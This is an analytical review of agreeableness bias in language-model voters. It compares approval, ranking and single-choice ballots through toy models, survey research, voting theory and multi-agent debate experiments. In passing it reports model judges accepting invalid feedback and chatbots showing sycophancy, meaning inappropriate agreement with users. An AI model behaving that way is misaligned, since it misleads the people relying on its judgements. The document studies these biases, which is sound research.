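# Partial Ballots and Full Rankings: Agreeableness Bias in Language-Model Voters

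## How language models vote and what agreeableness bias means

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can cast a vote. Software gives a list of options and a ballot to several models, or to several copies of one model, and a voting rule turns the completed ballots into a winner. A model voter is any language model that casts a ballot, whether for itself or in the role of a person or community. Some model voters endorse nearly every option they see, a tendency called agreeableness bias, and a group of such voters has trouble deciding anything. One proposed remedy is to make each voter rank all the options from best to worst, since it can't rank them all first.

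### One disagreement on four ballots

Suppose a shop runs three agents (language models that each work on a task in a set role) to find out why its payment page keeps failing. Agent 1 proposes a slow database (A), agent 2 a rounding error in the prices (B), and agent 3 an expired security certificate (C). The shop can investigate only one of these today, so the agents vote. Each agent has a definite order of preference: A, B, C for agent 1; B, A, C for agent 2; and C, B, A for agent 3.

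| Ballot | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single choice | A | B | C | Three-way tie |
| Approval, best two | A, B | A, B | B, C | B 3, A 2, C 1 |
| Approval, everything | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | Three-way tie |
| Pairwise choices | A over B, A over C, B over C | B over A, B over C, A over C | C over B, C over A, B over A | B beats A and C, 2 to 1 each |
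| Full ranking | A, B, C | B, A, C | C, B, A | Depends on the voting rule |

On a single-choice ballot, each agent names one option, and here each names its own. On an approval ballot, an agent marks every option it accepts, so the result depends on how far down its own preference order each agent goes. In a pairwise choice, an agent picks the better of two options, and comparing every pair among three options takes three choices. A full ranking puts all the options in order. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) defines it by two conditions: the voter places one of any two options above the other, and if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.

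Single-choice and approval ballots are partial ballots because they record only part of a voter's preferences. A ballot that asks for only the top few ranks is also partial, though its name can suggest otherwise. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had models vote on 24 city projects for Zurich. Their "Ranked" ballot asked for the best five in order and left the other 19 unranked.

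The ballot format determines how much a voter can express. With m options, a voter who picks just one has m possible ballots. An approval ballot has a yes-or-no mark for each option, which gives 2^m possible ballots. A ranking has m options for first place, m − 1 for second and so on, which gives m! possible rankings. Comparing every pair takes m(m − 1)/2 questions with two possible answers each.

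| Ballot | Possible ballots | m = 3 | m = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single choice | m | 3 | 5 |
| Approval | 2^m | 8 | 32 |
| Full ranking | m! | 6 | 120 |
| All pairwise choices | 2^(m(m − 1)/2) | 8 | 1,024 |

With three options there are actually more approval ballots than rankings. Rankings overtake at four options (24 against 16) and then run away. (Some authors leave out the blank approval ballot, as *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) does, which gives 7 and 31.)

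The raw count is a poor guide to which ballot is more informative, though, because the two record different things. A ranking records the order of the voter's preferences, while an approval ballot records only which options fall above the voter's cut-off. Agent 1 could honestly approve nothing, A alone, A and B, or all three without changing its ranking. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark of small elections for model voters and had to set a fixed rule, which defines a sincere approval ballot as the top half of the voter's ranking, rounded up, so two options out of three or three out of five. For a voter with a definite order, agreeableness on an approval ballot amounts to moving the cut-off to the bottom of its ranking.

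Pairwise choices can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can express. Of the 8 possible sets of pairwise answers for three options, 6 match a ranking and 2 are cycles (this one and its reverse). With five options, only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets match a ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found pairwise preferences in language models that no single ordering could explain. A model that gives a ranking may still contradict it when choosing between pairs of options.

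### Five ways to count

Five voting rules recur in the experiments.

- Plurality gives one point to each ballot's favourite, and the option with the most points wins. On the payment page this is the three-way tie.
- The approval count gives one point to every option that a ballot approves, and again the highest total wins. A ballot that approves everything adds one point to each total and so leaves the gaps between them as they were.
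- Borda gives m − r points to the option in position r, which with three options means 2, 1 and 0. The three rankings above give B 4 points, A 3 and C 2.
- Instant runoff counts each ballot for its highest remaining option, eliminates the option with the fewest votes and repeats. On the payment page the first round is a tie, so a tie-break must choose which option to drop. Dropping A or C makes B the winner, while dropping B hands the win to A.
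- Schulze looks at head-to-head majorities. It traces chains of victories (A beats B, B beats C), rates each chain by its weakest link, and ranks one option above another if the strongest chain in that direction is the stronger, as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets out. B wins here, since it beats both rivals outright.

Each counting rule usually comes with its own type of ballot. A study that compares approval voting with Borda therefore changes both the ballot and the rule, and either could explain a difference in the winner. Full rankings let a study compare some rules on the same ballots. For example, a program can take each voter's first choice from the rankings and count by plurality, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues do. But it would have to invent a cut-off to turn the rankings into approvals.

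### Where models vote

Language models most often vote to choose an answer. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 systems in which several language-model agents work together and found that most either let a single agent decide or used plurality voting. Some later designs try other ballots. In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, Qiu and Gill (2026) gave four agents different teaching roles: breaking the task into steps, correcting errors, encouraging the student, and prompting the student to reflect. Each agent proposes a reply to a simulated student, and the four then vote on which reply the student sees. Qiu and Gill tested single-choice, approval and full-ranking ballots, as well as a cumulative ballot, on which each agent spreads 25 points over the proposals.

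Voting can also combine several responses from a single model. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025), the model answers the same question several times, giving a ranked list of answers each time. The method then combines the lists by instant runoff, Borda or mean reciprocal rank (a score of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third).

Simulated referendums are simpler because the ballot offers only yes or no. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models text from the official voter booklets for 48 real Swiss federal votes and asked for a one-word answer on each.

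Models have also begun to vote as delegates. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI delegates rank statements for the people they represent. The delegates must submit full rankings, but the stated reason is that the Schulze method needs them and is unrelated to agreeableness.

### What counts as agreeableness

Agreeableness bias is a tendency to endorse options or statements regardless of their merit. This disregard for merit is what defines the bias, and it is also the hard part to measure. People use this term, or similar ones, for three different behaviours.

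One form of agreeableness bias is approving many options on a ballot, and in some experiments agents approve every answer on the list. This form matters most for the choice between partial ballots and full rankings.

Language-model judges also tend to accept invalid work, which Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) call "agreeableness bias" in *Beyond Consensus*. They had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on students' faulty Python programs, and compared the verdicts with human labels where these were available. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (a high true positive rate) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (a low true negative rate). Accuracy alone hides this bias because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 90% of the time. For the same reason, a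 high endorsement rate proves little unless we know how many of the options deserved endorsement.

Survey research has an older term, acquiescence bias, for people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for this bias in five models but found that in English they leaned towards "no", usually even when the question was "Do you disagree?" and "no" meant agreement. Barmettler also found a lean towards "no" in two of the nine referendum models. When shown the short German summaries, Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals.

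It would be a mistake to treat agreeableness as one trait that a model either has or lacks. The model judges in Jain and colleagues' study label each piece of feedback valid or invalid separately, whereas a model voter is given rival options side by side. Over-acceptance in the first setting makes over-approval in the second plausible but does not establish it.

Several other things can produce the same ballots, or ballots that look much the same.

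Sycophancy is telling a user what they seem to want to hear. A model voter that has seen no user's opinion has nobody to flatter, yet it can still approve every option on the list. Even with sycophancy, it is hard to distinguish fair agreement from unfair agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three models graded the same 28,402 chatbot responses for inappropriate agreement, and each pair of graders matched only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.39 and 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

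A voter conforms when it moves towards what other voters have said. Ko, Shin and colleagues, in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, treat conformity as separate from the influence of an apparent expert, a dominant speaker or a persuasive style. A voter can conform only if it sees the others' answers, so a secret ballot cast before any discussion rules conformity out. After discussion, it is hard to isolate. In Qiu and Gill's tutoring system, the proposal that led the first vote lost the final one in 56% to 70% of turns, depending on the ballot. But the agents had read criticism and rewritten their proposals between the votes, so some of those reversals may reflect better proposals rather than social pressure.

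A position effect is a change in the answer caused only by the order of the options. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judge models on pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders and allowing no ties. Swapping the order flipped the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. Order can also affect approval ballots. In the voting theory of *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, the order in which a sincere voter sees the options can lead her to approve one and reject another that she likes better.

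An agent may also approve every option because they are all good. On Qiu and Gill's approval ballot, each agent marks every proposal it considers acceptable, and four competent replies to a confused student may well all be acceptable. If they are, an agent that marks all four has answered correctly, and the vote fails to choose a reply because of the question, not because of a fault in the voter.

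Suppose the three agents on the payment page have no real view and would approve anything. If they are asked for full rankings, as the proposed remedy requires, they will still produce them, perhaps by copying the order in which the answers appeared. If all three write A, B, C for that reason, Borda gives A 6 points, B 3 and C 0, a wide margin that reflects only the order of the list. Full rankings leave no room for over-approval, so it can't show up on the ballots, but that doesn't mean the voters judge the options any better.

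Whether full rankings make model voters less biased is a separate question from whether they help the group decide better. In Qiu and Gill's experiment, 14% of final votes were still tied after a second round with approval ballots, compared with 5% with rankings. Yet on science questions, the simulated students' scores rose more under approval (by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1) than under ranking (0.04). With about 60 interactions per condition, that difference may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that a decisive vote is a good one.

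## Why the form of the ballot could matter: theory and survey research

The idea behind full rankings is that a voter's general readiness to say yes raises their rating of every option by the same amount. More options then reach the threshold for approval, but their order doesn't change. A small model with made-up numbers makes this exact.

Suppose voter i values option j at u_ij and approves it if

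u_ij + b_i > t

Here t is the threshold an option must pass, and b_i is the voter's general tendency to agree, which is the same for every option. Suppose agent 1 from the payment page values A at 0.9, B at 0.6 and C at 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Lean b_i | A | B | C | Approves | Ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | A | A, B, C |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | A, B | A, B, C |
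| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | A, B, C | A, B, C |

The bias b_i never changes the ranking because the ranking depends only on differences. A goes above B if (u_iA + b_i) − (u_iB + b_i) is positive, and b_i cancels. A lean towards "no", like the one Braun found in English, cancels in the same way.

The approval condition depends only on t − b_i, so a voter with a lean of 0.3 and a bar of 0.5 approves exactly what an unbiased voter with a bar of 0.2 approves. We therefore can't tell from approval ballots alone whether a voter is agreeable or just has low standards, but we can tell by asking the same question in two opposite ways.

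### Leans that a ranking keeps

Some leans favour particular options. A voter may give extra credit to the first option listed, or to the most fluently written one. If this extra credit is b_ij, voter i's score for option j becomes u_ij + b_i + b_ij. The difference between the scores for options A and B then includes b_iA − b_iB, which doesn't cancel.

Suppose agent 1 has no general lean but gives C a bonus of 0.4 because C's proposal reads well. C's score rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and the agent ranks A, C, B. On an approval ballot it would mark all three, which looks like agreeableness even though b_i is zero. The approval ballot leaves B and C tied, whereas the ranking puts C ahead of B, which the agent values twice as highly. So when an agent leans toward a particular option, a full ranking can distort its vote more than an approval ballot does.

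Shuffling the options helps with only some of these biases. If the software shuffles the list separately for each voter, the advantage of being listed first goes to different options and tends to even out over many voters, though less reliably with only three. Shuffling doesn't reduce a bias toward fluent writing, because an option's wording stays the same in every position.

Pairwise questions can cancel the general lean or keep it, depending on the wording. When asked "Which is better, A or B?", the voter compares two scores, so b_i cancels. When asked "Do you agree that A is better than B?", the voter says yes if u_iA − u_iB + b_i > 0. With a lean of 0.4 and the values above, agent 1 agrees that A is better than B (0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7) and also that B is better than A (−0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1). This contradiction reveals the lean even if no one knows which option is really better. An experimenter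 who asks the agreement question in only one order may mistake the lean for a preference.

### Approving everything is abstaining

An approve-all ballot leaves the gaps between the totals unchanged, so it has the same effect on the result as abstaining. If every voter casts one, any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must make every option a winner. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* calls this requirement total unanimity.

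A simple model with three voters and three options can be used to estimate how often this would leave a group stuck. Each voter independently approves all three options with probability q, and otherwise approves one option picked at random.

| Voters who approve everything | Probability | Chance of a tie for first place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | q³ | 1 |
| 2 | 3q²(1 − q) | 0 |
| 1 | 3q(1 − q)² | 2/3 |
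| 0 | (1 − q)³ | 2/9 |

With two approve-all ballots, the third voter's pick wins by one point. With one, the other two voters tie unless they happen to agree. Multiplying across the rows and adding up gives

P(tie) = q³ + 2q(1 − q)² + (2/9)(1 − q)³

| q | Tie | One voter decides alone | Two or three voters decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 22% | 0% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 38% | 4% |
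| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The third column is arguably more worrying than the second. At q = 0.8 the group reaches a decision in 42% of votes, but a single voter makes about nine out of ten of those decisions. That is fine if the voter who distinguishes between the options knows something about them, but bad if that voter is merely fussy. The tie rate is also a poor gauge of how many voters approve everything. It stays within half a percentage point of 40% from q = 0.3 to q = 0.5, because the extra approve-all ballots create more votes that one voter settles alone.

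The calculation assumes that the voters are independent, but copies of one language model may well not be. In the extreme case where either all three approve everything or none does, the chance of a tie is q + (2/9)(1 − q), which is 61% at q = 0.5 and 84% at q = 0.8. However, voters who pick well rather than at random would agree more and tie less.

An approve-all ballot is no longer neutral when the rule has a fixed threshold, such as funding every project that more than half the voters approve, because it moves every project closer to that threshold. The extreme case is the nomination rule in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, under which an option wins if at least one voter approves it, so a single approve-all ballot makes every option win.

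A single-choice ballot would also address these ties, because it too rules out approving everything. The row for q = 0 is in effect such a ballot. Rankings still produce fewer ties than single choices, even when the votes are random. Three random rankings counted by Borda tie for first place in 5 of 36 cases (14%), compared with 22% for three random single choices.

### The missing zero point

The main objection to full rankings is that voters can't use them to say "none of these is acceptable". Suppose a second voter values A, B and C at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. With the bar at 0.5 and no lean, this voter approves nothing, yet it ranks the options A, B, C, just as agent 1 does. If the payment page is failing because of an outage at the card company, which isn't on the list, honest approval ballots could come back empty and alert the shop to the problem with the list, while honest rankings will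 lead the shop to check the database.

Agreeableness also suppresses this warning. If the second voter has a lean of 0.3, its scores become 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, so it approves all three. Its approval ballot then omits the warning, which a ranking could not have expressed at all.

One repair is to add "none of these" as an extra line that the voter ranks along with the options, and to count everything above the line as acceptable. This restores the zero point, but it can also bring back the lean. If the voter leans towards the real options and not towards the line, it places an option above the line when u_ij + b_i > t, which is the same condition as for approval. The lean b_i would still not affect the order among the real options, so the ballot is no worse than a plain ranking, but it can't be trusted on how many options are acceptable.

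A ranking removes an agent's general lean, b_i, from the data by discarding the information that the lean distorts. The lean still affects the agent's answer if it later faces a yes-or-no question, such as whether to deploy a particular repair.

### Ratings and rankings from people

Survey researchers can measure acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a claim whatever it says, by wording a claim in two opposite ways and showing each person one version at random. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* did this with true and false stories from American election campaigns. For example, some people judged a claim that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged a claim that he had not. Without acquiescence, the share who accept the first wording should equal the share who reject the second. The gap averaged about 12 percentage points on one online panel and about 5 on a higher-quality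 one. On the first panel, people who reported postgraduate degrees seemed the most prone to acquiesce. The second panel did not show this pattern, which the paper attributes to inattentive and fraudulent answers, so some apparent acquiescence is probably just people not reading the question.

Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, tested whether rankings avoid this bias, using an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. *The Measurement of Values for Children* describes the experiment in detail. Two randomly chosen groups sorted 13 qualities of a child, such as honesty and obedience. They picked the three most desirable and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. This produced a coarse ranking with five levels rather than a full ranking. A third group rated each quality separately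 on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

Among the 973 parents in the analysis, ratings and rankings put the qualities in almost the same order for the group as a whole (a correlation of 0.97), with honesty at the top of both. The individual answers looked very different. All 13 ratings were positively correlated, so a parent who rated one quality highly tended to rate the others highly too, even those that ought to conflict. In the ratings, valuing a child's independence went together with valuing conformity (a correlation of 0.68 between the two underlying factors), whereas the rankings put them at opposite ends of one scale. *The Measurement of Values for Children* suggests that people differ in which part of the rating scale they use, which is the same difference that b_i represents. Parents' education, income, occupation, race and religion explained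 44% of the variation in the ranking-based measure and 27% in the rating-based one, and the paper favored rankings.

However, moving one quality up a ranking pushes another down, so some of the opposition between independence and conformity comes from the format. In a full ranking of m options whose positions vary equally, the average correlation between two options must be −1/(m − 1), which is −1/2 for three options, whatever the voters think. A parent who prizes both independence and obedience can show this with ratings but not with a ranking. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) later argued in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* that ratings are the more valid measure.

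The group result matters most for voting, and the tendency to give high ratings did little harm to it. Ratings can remain useful under a bias that would make an approval ballot useless, because they have more levels. A generous parent can still give honesty a 5 and neatness a 4, while a voter who approves both can't show which one they prefer.

Another remedy, available with ratings, is to subtract each person's average from all of that person's scores. In the model, agent 1's inflated scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.3, 0 and −0.3, the same as its unbiased scores would give. This removes b_i and keeps the distances between options, which a ranking discards. Like a ranking, it loses the zero point. It also fails if the voter has pushed several options to the top of the scale. If a voter approves every option, all the adjusted scores are zero.

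People can also endorse everything on a ranking unless the software rejects tied ranks. *Revisiting “yes/no” versus “check all that apply”* (Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, 2015) reports a British experiment in which some people misunderstood a ranking task and gave every item, or all but one, the same rank.

### Ticking a list or answering one by one

On an approval ballot, the voter can either tick the acceptable options on a list or answer yes or no to each option in turn. The two forms are equivalent in the lean model, but people respond to them differently.

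Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, had students at Washington State University either tick the options that applied in a list or answer a forced-choice question, which here means a compulsory yes or no for each option, not a choice between two options. Across 16 comparisons, students said yes to an average of 5.0 options in the forced-choice format and ticked an average of 4.1 in the check-all format. They also took about two and a half times as long to answer the forced-choice questions.

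Smyth and colleagues argued that the extra yes answers people give when asked about options one by one are better answers, rather than signs of a lean towards yes. Students who took longer than average over a tick list marked 5.6 options, more than the one-by-one average, while faster students marked 3.7 and favoured options near the top. This suggests that hurried people stop once they have ticked a few. To check for acquiescence, the researchers added a "neutral" or "don't know" answer to two of the one-by-one questions. If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, the new answer should have drawn people away from "yes", but it did not.

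Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, asked 4,581 American adults about unpleasant experiences, such as losing a home to foreclosure or needing treatment for addiction. People have little reason to claim these falsely, even to be agreeable, and some reason to hide them, so a higher figure is probably nearer the truth. Asking about each experience separately gave figures 8 percentage points higher on average than a tick list, which suggests that the list missed genuine yeses. The order of the items from most to least common hardly changed between the two formats.

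The evidence is less clear for opinions, which are closer to what a voter gives. Nicolaas and colleagues asked British adults which of eight policies would reduce poverty and which of eight things they liked about their neighbourhood. On average, 61% of people supported a poverty policy when asked about each one separately, compared with 36% when given a tick list. For the neighbourhood items, the figures were 72% and 49%. Here, taking more time over the tick list did not close the gap, so half-hearted answering looks like a weaker explanation. Follow-up interviews with 37 people also found something close to b_i, in that those who were torn about a policy mostly said yes, as did nearly all of those who answered without thinking.

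These findings are consistent with each other if the lean matters most near the bar. Someone who has never lost a home is so far below the bar that no plausible b_i will produce a yes, but a small lean is enough for someone who already half believes that higher pensions would reduce poverty. Model voters who choose among several competent proposals are probably also close to the bar, where over-approval occurs most easily and is hardest to prove.

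The gap may not be the same size in language models, which don't have people's reasons for hurrying down a list. But a result for "approval voting" could still depend on which form of the ballot the models were given, so a comparison with rankings should hold that form fixed.

### When the order of the options decides the vote

Lau and Kennedy also found that an item's position can matter a great deal. In an earlier survey about personal traits, people ticked whichever trait came first 14 points more often than whichever came last, while one-by-one questions showed no such effect. Two papers by Federico Fioravanti and Zoi Terzopoulou work out how order effects can affect an election, although they study a contrast effect rather than a preference for the top of the list.

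In *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, each voter has a true ranking and a cut-off below which options are unacceptable. She sees the options one at a time and approves an option if it is acceptable and better than everything she has already seen. The best option so far is the anchor, and she can't take back an approval. Suppose a voter prefers A to B to C and finds all three acceptable. If she sees A first, she approves only A. If she sees C, then A, then B, she approves C and A but rejects B because she has already seen A. She approves all three only if she sees them in the order C, B, A.

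The order in which voters see the options can reverse a result. Suppose two voters prefer a to b, three prefer b to a, and all five find both options acceptable. If each voter sees their favourite first, they approve only that option, and b wins by 3 to 2. If everyone sees a first, the two who prefer a approve only a, the other three approve both, and a wins by 5 to 3.

A voting rule is anchor-proof if changing the order in which voters see the options never changes the winners. For approval ballots, only a constant rule, one that gives the same result whatever the ballots say, is anchor-proof. The proof starts from the fact that if a rule is not constant, two sets of ballots give different winners. If the first set is changed into the second one voter at a time, at some step a single voter's change must alter the result. This voter's two ballots can be chosen so that they share at least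 one option. If her favourite is among the shared options, she would cast either ballot with the same preferences, depending on the order she saw. The order alone can therefore change the winner, even if only one voter is susceptible to it.

The order matters most in groups that find everything acceptable. It has no effect if each voter accepts only her favourite, but if everyone accepts everything, it can change the result for every possible set of preferences. This holds under any rule that satisfies total unanimity and picks its winners from the unanimously approved options when there are any. In a system of agents, whoever writes the prompt controls that order.

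Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots*, then let the voter rank the options she kept. She always keeps her favourite, since it is acceptable and nothing she saw earlier can beat it, and she always ranks it first. A rule that counts only first choices, such as plurality, is therefore immune to anchoring.

Only rules that depend solely on first choices are anchor-proof. Suppose two sets of ballots have the same first choices but differ lower down. If every voter sees her favourite first, each ballot shrinks to that one name, so the two sets become identical. An anchor-proof rule must give the same winners before and after this reordering, so it must give the same winners for both original sets and can't use anything below first place. Borda, instant runoff and Schulze all use the lower ranks, so none of them is anchor-proof.

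The theorem is about partial ballots, on which the order matters because it makes options drop off. If the voter must rank every option and does so according to her true preferences, nothing drops off, the order has no effect, and Borda is as safe as plurality. In this model, the theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer full rankings to truncated ones.

Anchoring in this model also has the opposite effect to agreeableness. It can only remove approvals, whereas the worry about language-model voters is that they approve too many options. The model also assumes that a voter always recognises her favourite. A language-model voter usually receives all the options in a single prompt, and if it favours the first one listed strongly enough, its first choice changes too, so even plurality voting is affected.

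## Experiments with groups of agents that vote on answers

When language models debate exam questions and settle them by approval voting, the vote can fail to produce a decision more often than it succeeds. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, found this in groups of three agents and attributed it to the agents' agreeableness. They also inferred that more restrictive ballots make a decision easier, which is an argument for having agents rank the answers. Their data clearly show that approval votes stall, but the evidence that agreeableness is the cause is much weaker.

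### One debate with seven possible endings

In the experiment, three agents debate each question. All three run on the same model, either the 8-billion- or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. They differ in their personas, which the model writes to suit the question. For a question about choirs at a concert hall, for example, it created a choir conductor, a music journalist and a "music connoisseur". In each of three turns, the agents speak once, one after another, and each can accept the answer so far or try to improve it.

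Each agent then writes a final answer, and these three answers become the options on the ballot. If the vote ties, the agents discuss the question for another turn and vote again. If the vote is still tied after the fifth turn, the system uses the first agent's answer.

Kaesberg and colleagues compared four ballots, which asked agents to name the best of three answers (single choice), rank all three, approve as many as they liked, or divide a budget of points among them (cumulative voting). To count the rankings, the system added up each answer's positions, which picks the same winner as a Borda count. Three other versions of the debate used consensus instead of a ballot and ended when more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents agreed with the current answer.

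The prompts differ in more than reply format. On the single-choice ballot, the agent has to vote for "the best solution". On the approval ballot, it can approve "any number of solutions", and the prompt doesn't indicate what deserves approval or that the group needs a single winner. An agent that approves all three answers because it finds them passable has therefore followed its instructions.

The questions came from six datasets, and each protocol ran three times on a sample from each dataset. Three datasets mainly test knowledge: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), MMLU-Pro (a harder version) and GPQA (science questions that are difficult to answer with a web search). The other three test reasoning: StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps), MuSR (murder mysteries) and SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage, which sometimes doesn't contain the answer).

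On MMLU, the votes of the 8B agents ended as follows.

| Ballot | Decided at the first vote | Decided one turn later | Reached the turn limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single choice | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Cumulative | 94.0% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Full ranking | 91.2% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Approval | 26.7% | 14.3% | 59.0% |

Kaesberg and colleagues count all 59% as failures, although some of those votes may have produced a winner on the last attempt. They attribute the failures to agents that "often simply vote for all answers" because nothing forces them to choose.

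The single-choice ballot is also a partial ballot, and votes that used it stalled least often. The stalling therefore seems to come from unlimited approval rather than from partial ballots in general. A designer who only wants the group to reach a decision does not need rankings.

The single-choice votes produced suspiciously few ties. Three voters who picked at random would tie 22% of the time, but these agents tied in under 1% of first votes. Copies of one model that read the same three answers mostly pick the same one, and it isn't always the right one. In one sample debate, the question was about English, but the passage covered Czech grammar and didn't answer it. Two agents correctly wrote that the answer was unknown, but all three voted for the third agent's answer, a long, confident rule about English word order.

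Ranked votes tied more often than single-choice votes here, the reverse of what happens with random votes. For example, if two agents rank the answers A, B, C and the third ranks them B, C, A, then A wins a single-choice vote by 2 to 1, but a Borda count ties A and B at 4 points each.

The accuracy scores are less dramatic than the tie rates. The table gives the 8B agents' scores, with the standard deviation over the three runs. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on SQuAD 2.0, where they measure overlap with the reference answer.

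| Dataset | Approval | Full ranking | Single choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 43.0 ± 2.1 | 49.2 ± 1.5 | 53.3 ± 1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 29.2 ± 5.2 | 33.1 ± 4.6 | 32.0 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA | 31.3 ± 2.6 | 27.3 ± 3.9 | 30.5 ± 0.9 |
| StrategyQA | 58.7 ± 0.4 | 56.2 ± 3.4 | 58.5 ± 0.9 |
| MuSR | 50.9 ± 4.0 | 52.5 ± 0.0 | 55.2 ± 1.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 46.5 ± 1.4 | 58.0 ± 0.8 | 56.2 ± 0.5 |

Ranking beats approval on four datasets and loses on GPQA and StrategyQA. Only the gaps on MMLU and SQuAD 2.0 are clearly larger than the variation between runs. Ranking also loses to single choice on four of the six datasets, so the extra information in a ranking did not improve accuracy.

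The paper's main result is that, with the 8B model, voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher than consensus on the reasoning datasets, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher on the knowledge datasets. The voting averages exclude approval voting because it so rarely produced a decision. About two-thirds of the reasoning gap comes from MuSR, where the model had trouble following the prompt in the consensus debates.

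### Agreeable agents or identical answers?

An approval vote also ties when the agents agree. The options on the ballot are the agents' final answers, and two or three of them may be the same. The sample ballots that Kaesberg and colleagues print list identical answers as separate options. If all three agents have answered "yes" and "yes" is right, a careful voter should approve all three. The vote then ties, the agents talk for another turn, and the vote ties again.

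On StrategyQA this is unavoidable. The questions allow only "yes" or "no", so at least two of the three answers must agree. Suppose that each agent is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that every agent then approves the right answers and nothing else. The vote has a single winner only if exactly one answer is right, and the chance of that is

P(decision) = 3p(1 − p)²

With p = 0.585, the single-choice score in the table, this comes to 30%. Voters with perfect judgement and no agreeableness would therefore tie in about 70% of first votes, and the real agents tied in 77.5%. The agents' answers are not independent, since they have just talked to each other, but correlated answers produce more duplicates and therefore more ties.

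The tie rates for the individual datasets come from Kaesberg's (2024) master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, which is a longer account of the same experiment. It is dated December 2024 and was posted in July 2026, but the runs are not new, and the scores match the paper's to the decimal. The thesis adds a dataset of difficult maths problems and a protocol in which a separate "judge" agent reads the three answers and writes the final one, so no tie can occur.

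| Dataset | 8B: single-choice score | 8B: approval votes at the limit | 70B: single-choice score | 70B: approval votes at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrategyQA | 58.5 | 67% | 81.2 | 86% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.2 | 54% | 69.5 | 91% |
| MuSR | 55.2 | 54% | 59.3 | 93% |
| MMLU | 53.3 | 59% | 75.5 | 89% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.0 | 49% | 56.5 | 83% |
| GPQA | 30.5 | 43% | 45.7 | 89% |
| Maths | 9.5 | 16% | 12.0 | 51% |

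The number of rounds approval voting needs varies with the task and model, although Kaesberg writes that the protocols need similar numbers of rounds regardless of either. With the 8B model, approval votes tend to stall more on the datasets where the agents are more often right. On every dataset, the 70B model scores higher than the 8B model and its approval votes stall more.

Duplicate answers would produce this pattern. Agents that know the answer give the same one and then approve every copy of it, while agents that are guessing give different answers. If agents simply approved answers regardless of merit, there would be no reason for stalling to rise with accuracy. Still, the larger model may also be more agreeable, and the link between accuracy and stalling in its results is weak when maths is excluded. Duplicates also don't easily explain why approval votes stalled far less on maths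 than on MMLU, since in the debates that required unanimity, the 8B agents had all agreed by the third turn about as often on maths problems (92%) as on MMLU (94%). Perhaps agents that say they agree about a maths problem still write down different final answers.

Kaesberg and colleagues measured how similar the final answers were on StrategyQA. They turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and found an average cosine similarity of 0.888 between the vectors (1 means that two vectors point the same way). This makes it more plausible that agents sincerely approved of all three answers, but doesn't establish it, because "yes" and "no" answers with similar explanations can also have similar vectors. A count of how often agents approved right and wrong answers would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't include one.

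In a related test, the researchers showed agents a group's final answer, told them to "critically evaluate" it, and asked whether they agreed. Agents objected 99% of the time when the researchers swapped in an irrelevant answer and 75% of the time when they swapped in a deliberately wrong one, so these agents are clearly able to disagree.

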